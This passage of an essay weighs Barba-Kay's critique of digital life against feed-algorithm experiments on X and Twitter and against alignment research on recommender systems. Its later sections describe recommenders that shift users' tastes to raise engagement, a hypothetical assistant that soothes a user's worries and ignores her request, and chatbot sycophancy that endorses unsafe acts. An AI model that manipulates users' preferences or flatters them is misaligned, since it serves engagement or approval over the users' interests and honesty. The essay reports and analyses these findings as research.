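The longest of the experiments on X tested the company's own algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them finished. Neither feed affected hostility between the parties or which party people identified with. But people who had been using the chronological feed and switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions on a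 combined index of current issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. This result comes from about 1,200 people who had not been using X's default setting, so they may not be typical.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If the same thing happens elsewhere, the null result from Facebook and Instagram does not show that those feeds were harmless, because participants had used the algorithm for years before researchers switched it off. The finding also gives Barba-Kay some support, because the algorithm had helped shape a list of followed accounts that looks like a record of the user's own choices.

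The evidence gives less support to Barba-Kay's account of where the trouble comes from. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional news media. Demoting news matters for a shared world because news organizations produce much of what people in different circles read in common. But a company could rank news higher without making the internet any less digital. American Affairs makes the related criticism that Barba-Kay says very little about political economy, meaning the laws and business incentives under which these companies operate.

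### What could count against the thesis

Barba-Kay's argument about context could hold despite all of these results. Even the chronological feed on X differs from user to user, because it shows posts from the accounts each one follows. Piccardi and colleagues altered feeds that were already personal, and Liu and colleagues varied only the slant of the suggestions. None of the researchers compared a personalized feed with a common one, like the front page of a paper that half the town reads. They also changed feeds for individuals, and because a common context belongs to a group, changing one person's feed for seven weeks would not restore that context if it had been lost.

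Barba-Kay's thesis that personalized feeds weaken a shared world is at some risk of becoming untestable, which would make it weak. If hostility rises, he can say people have lost their common setting. If it stays flat, he can say they have drifted too far apart even to quarrel properly. To make the thesis testable, he would have to say what people who still share a world can do that others cannot.

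Personalized feeds might weaken people's knowledge of what others know. To test this, researchers could ask residents of a town which local issues matter most and what they think their neighbours would say. If feeds reduce common context, heavy users should guess worse than light users of similar age and education, and the gap should widen over time. If no gap ever appeared, that would count against the reconstructed claim about personalization. Recording what all these people had seen would be harder. Le Merrer and colleagues calculate that on a site with only 100 items, where recommendations depend on the last five a person visited, an archivist would need 10 billion visits to observe every version.

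The claim about speech would be easier to test. Researchers could show people the same disagreeable post about a local plan, with or without a few true facts about its author, such as how long she has lived there and what she stands to lose. If Barba-Kay is right, readers who see those facts should treat her more fairly. If they read the post just as harshly either way, context would matter less than he thinks. Even if the facts helped, the study wouldn't show whether people would bother to read them outside an experiment. To test the claim about community, researchers would have to assign whole groups, such as schools or villages, to different rules about phones and see whether people with less access to feeds became better at settling disputes.

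Comparisons between countries would help too. The reviewer for The Point likens the book to Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, and no seven-week experiment would have settled Tocqueville's claims either. But Tocqueville was a Frenchman writing about America, and could compare one society with another. The reviewer for Atla finds Barba-Kay's outlook "noticeably limited" to that of an American scholar of Western philosophy, and asks whether his argument applies to people with no significant access to digital technology. The experiments on feeds are similarly limited, since they all concern American politics. If the technology itself dissolves common life, the same damage should appear wherever people use it, including in countries with quite different parties, newspapers and families. If the damage appeared mainly in the United States, American politics would be the likelier cause.

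## Recommender systems as an early case of misaligned optimization

Some AI researchers treat the recommender system as an early case of misaligned optimization, in which a system meets a measured target that differs from what people value. Barba-Kay does not appear to have discussed this research, so the comparison with his argument is a reconstruction. He and the researchers agree that a service can change what its users want, but they disagree about whether a better service would solve the problem.

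In a passage from his book reproduced by the audio journal Mars Hill Audio, Barba-Kay calls AI in general "the ultimate expression of modern science's founding gambit". The gambit was to set aside what natural phenomena mean and concentrate on predicting and controlling them. He grants that the gambit has brought enormous benefits. But AI can already reach effective conclusions that nobody can explain, and he expects a world in which "prediction loses touch with explanation altogether". Atla's reviewer reports that he also accuses people of striving to dominate others by creating an obedient AI in their own image.

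The worry about prediction applies to feeds, because a recommender system can predict that someone will click on a video without any account of why. She may be curious, bored or annoyed, and the click looks the same in each case. Alignment researchers start from much the same problem.

### Clicks as a target

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system act on the values of the people it serves. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) defines the recommender alignment problem as matching recommendations to the goals of users, designers and society. Clickbait is one of its earliest examples. Many early systems ranked items by the chance of a click, as their designers had asked, and so favoured articles with lurid headlines over good articles with dull ones. Companies responded by also measuring how long people stayed on a page, and later by training software on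 examples that people had labelled as clickbait.

Stray and colleagues think this way of working is too slow and too narrow. Staff usually act only after a problem has spread, and they are most likely to notice problems that affect people like themselves. Their fixes may also cause new problems. A company that optimizes for time spent in the app instead of clicks, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

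Twitter's published code had a more elaborate target. *Probing the Ethical Boundaries of Personalization*, a student paper by Feng, Ibrahim and Yoo, lists the weights that the ranking system gave to its predictions. The chance of a like had a weight of 0.5, and the chance of a reply that the tweet's author would then engage with had a weight of 75, as much as 150 likes. The chance that the user would block the author or ask to see less had a weight of −74, and the chance of a report −369. Twitter therefore accounted for displeasure, but only if the user was likely to express it through one of these actions. Like the simplified formula that Brown reproduces, the code had no term for an argument that the user regretted without taking any of them.

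### When the system changes the user

Clicks are a poor measure of what people want, and what people want can also change in response to the feed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) traces one version of this second concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, who argued in 2019 that a system optimized to satisfy people's future preferences will influence those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. No one has to intend this. If people with certain tastes click more, training that rewards clicks over a long period will favour whatever produces those tastes.

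Suppose an app will show a reader 60 items. At first, she clicks on 50 percent of the essays and 40 percent of the short video clips. Every ten clips she sees raise her click rate for clips by five percentage points, while her rate for essays stays the same.

Essays alone yield 30 clicks on average. With clips alone, the first ten yield 4 clicks, the next ten 4.5, and so on:

4 + 4.5 + 5 + 5.5 + 6 + 6.5 = 31.5

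No mixture of the two gets more clicks, so a system that maximizes clicks over all 60 items shows her only clips, and by the end she clicks on 70 percent of them. A system that always picks the item she is most likely to click next never shows her a clip, because her click rate for clips starts at 40 percent, below the 50 percent for the alternative, and her taste doesn't change. The first system gets one and a half more clicks than the second by considerably changing her taste.

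Over 50 items the two strategies tie at 25 clicks, and over fewer, showing essays gets more clicks. Building systems that optimize over a short horizon is therefore a partial remedy, as Carroll and colleagues show. But if the reader had started out clicking on 55 percent of clips, such a system would have shown her clips from the beginning and changed her taste just as much. A short horizon can also make things worse. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses users' trust later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it.

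The example assumes that clips change people's tastes, as do the simulations that provide the best-known kind of evidence in this field. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences drifted toward whatever they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, so a system could get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes, and a system trained for long-term engagement did so. It scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a short-sighted system, but −0.08 against 1.99 when judged by the users' original preferences.

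The researchers then penalized the long-term system for recommendations that suited users' new preferences but not their initial ones, or not the ones they would have developed with a random feed. Its score by initial preferences rose to 6.21, but its engagement fell to 5.28, a loss of about 30 percent that a company might not accept. The random feed is a strange proxy for how preferences would develop naturally, though the researchers offer it only as an approximation. Barba-Kay would presumably say that someone who scrolls through random videos all evening is still learning what to want from a screen.

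The simulation shows that the mechanism can work under conditions the researchers chose to make it work. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how far it operates in practice. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) offers some evidence from a real video platform, where a campaign altered at most one in 400 of the recommendations users received. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2 percent and night-time use by nearly 15 percent, and some of the increase in engagement lasted for several weeks. The paper attributes this to the recommender system itself adapting to the campaign. The effect of a small intervention can evidently grow as a system and its users respond to each other. But people who watch more videos at night may not want to, so the result shows a change in habits but not whether anyone's preferences shifted.

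### Which taste should judge?

If we assume that a viewer's click rate measures how much she values a clip, then whether the clips were good for her depends on when we ask.

| Taste used to judge all 60 items | Essays only | Clips only |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at the start | 30 | 24 |
| Her taste as each item appears | 30 | 31.5 |
| Her taste at the end | 30 | 42 |

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper expresses these standards mathematically. In its notation, θ is a person's state of mind and R_θ is the value she places on an outcome while in that state. The first standard adds up her initial valuation, R_θ₀, over the whole series. The second adds up R_θₜ, which changes as she does, and the third adds up her final valuation. According to the paper, recommender systems trained for long-term engagement implicitly use the second standard.

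Judging a recommender by a user's starting taste can trap people, although it seems safe because the system gets no credit for changing the user's mind. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

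Judging by the final taste has the opposite fault, because any successful change in taste then counts as good. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her later satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health, if that were easier. She would then eat badly and feel content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

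The arithmetic alone can't settle this. If we swap "essays" and "clips" in the example, the app shows a lover of clips nothing but essays until she prefers them. The numbers are identical, but many people would now call the change an education. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples. They compare eight standards and find that each one either allows objectionable influence or is impractically cautious. The most cautious standard permits a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as well as having no system. In the original example, if the reader would have read essays without the app, this standard rules out the clips because she liked them less before her taste changed.

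This is the strongest support that the alignment research gives to Barba-Kay. All three rows of the table are based only on the reader's preferences, yet their results differ. To choose among them, someone has to ask which tastes are worth having, or at least which ways of acquiring a taste are acceptable. Barba-Kay thinks digital technology discourages this sort of question. But the researchers reached it by trying to specify a target for a machine, so the technical approach does not have to obscure it.

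### What users say they want

One obvious improvement is to ask people what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

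The tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Yet readers liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. Political tweets were the exception, and there readers preferred the newest ones by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. That extra time was therefore a misleading guide to what people wanted from political tweets, but the study does not show that engagement ranking generally fails to give people what they want.

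Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person had rated highest among the roughly twenty collected. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement timeline. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

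The study illustrates Barba-Kay's argument very well. The researchers replaced a crude target with a more respectful one, and the feed then showed users fewer of the people they would rather not meet. There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so they may have had few civil opponents to show. Second, when they broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility toward the other side fell sharply and users did not see more of their own side. This tie-breaking overrode nobody's stated wishes, since it applied only where the user had no preference, but it did serve an aim that users had not asked for.

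### Chatbots

A chatbot can adapt to its user more closely than a feed can, because it writes what the user reads. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Carroll and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that this resembles judging a system by the tastes its user ends up with. It can reward flattery, an air of authority or hiding information, as long as the rater ends up pleased. Researchers call the tendency to flatter and agree too readily sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research on personal advice in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

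Personal data may add to this. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalization makes chatbots accommodate users' feelings more, but that its effect on the chatbots' independence of judgment depends on the role they are playing. To check that personalization was responsible, the researchers also gave the chatbots neutral text of similar length and bare demographic facts.

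In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) seems to conflict with this preference for sycophancy. Its participants, who did not know which version they had used, slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the ordinary one.

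The two results are compatible. People may like a certain amount of agreement and find more than that cloying, and according to the second paper, companies may already have set their models to the level users prefer. If so, today's chatbots give people about as much flattery as they want, and in this respect are not misaligned with users' preferences. But that amount may not be good for them. According to the first paper's title, sycophantic AI makes dealing with humans feel harder and less satisfying over time. Barba-Kay, who wrote of a "someone" on the screen at our flattering disposal, would expect this effect.

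### If the system worked perfectly

Alignment researchers respond to these failures by looking for a better objective to optimize. Barba-Kay's argument implies that even the right objective would not be enough, because a system that followed our preferences perfectly would still shape us badly by teaching us to expect the world to do what we want.

An alignment researcher can answer that alignment is not the same as obedience, and that a well-designed system should supply resistance and surprise if people value them. Alice asked for an assistant that would refuse her. A language student may want a tutor who corrects every mistake, and a system that indulged her would be misaligned. Stray and colleagues also count society among those whose goals matter.

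Barba-Kay's best reply is that Alice may change her mind. If she can cancel her instruction at any moment, the assistant resists her only for as long as she likes, and she is like the walker with a car outside the door. If she cannot cancel it, somebody, probably a company, has decided whether her earlier or her current wishes should prevail. Stray and colleagues already worry about designers imposing their own moral views.

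In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the political philosopher Lazar (2024) argues that we should not simply eliminate the power that algorithms exercise over social life, because people can exercise it properly if they have justified ends, legitimate procedures and the authority to decide. A school also shapes what children want, but parents who object to the curriculum can complain to a school board, while users of a feed usually have nobody comparable to complain to.

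Barba-Kay's claim that obedient technology is dangerous also needs testing. Many obedient tools do no obvious harm, such as a library catalogue, which finds whatever book its users ask for without making them tyrannical. The claim is more plausible for technology that takes over some of the role of other people, such as a companion chatbot. If he is right, people who live with a perfectly accommodating system will grow less patient with friends who are not. If long-term users remained as patient as before, obedience would look much less dangerous than he thinks.

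Even if Barba-Kay is right, imperfect systems can be worse than perfect ones. A reader whose app follows her considered wish for essays may still come to expect too much obedience, but she is better off than a reader whose app turned her toward clips to gain one and a half clicks. His argument is a reason not to expect too much from redesign, but someone who accepts it need not oppose redesign.

### Redesign or refusal

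His own advice is more drastic. In a passage Salvo quotes, he says that people who want to treat digital technology ethically can only "disobey it" and "walk away". He says that this "will not be a permanent solution or a widespread one".

Walking away has the advantage over redesign that it does not depend on finding the correct target. Carroll and colleagues reach a distantly related result in some of their examples, where the only policy that every version of the person can accept is for the system to do nothing, though they warn that this standard may be too restrictive. They also point out that influence can be a system's main benefit, as with educational assistants and therapy chatbots. This counts against Barba-Kay's advice, because someone who gives up digital technology escapes the clips but also loses whatever would have changed her for the better.

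Refusal also does little for those who stay. If one user in a hundred leaves a platform, the other ninety-nine still have the same feed, and some of them need the platform for work or to keep in touch with their families. A change to the ranking reaches all of them, including people who have never thought about the matter. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a 2022 synthesis, has co-authors who work at Meta, Google and Spotify, so at least some people inside the industry are interested in such changes. But their employers still earn money from engagement, and staff interest alone will not be enough to get a redesign adopted if it cuts engagement by 30 percent.

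Some redesigns would make refusal easier. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of what they watched over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well their viewing matches their goals. A user who found she had watched 1,800 clips might ask for essays instead or delete the app. A company that took her answer seriously would have to make both choices equally easy.
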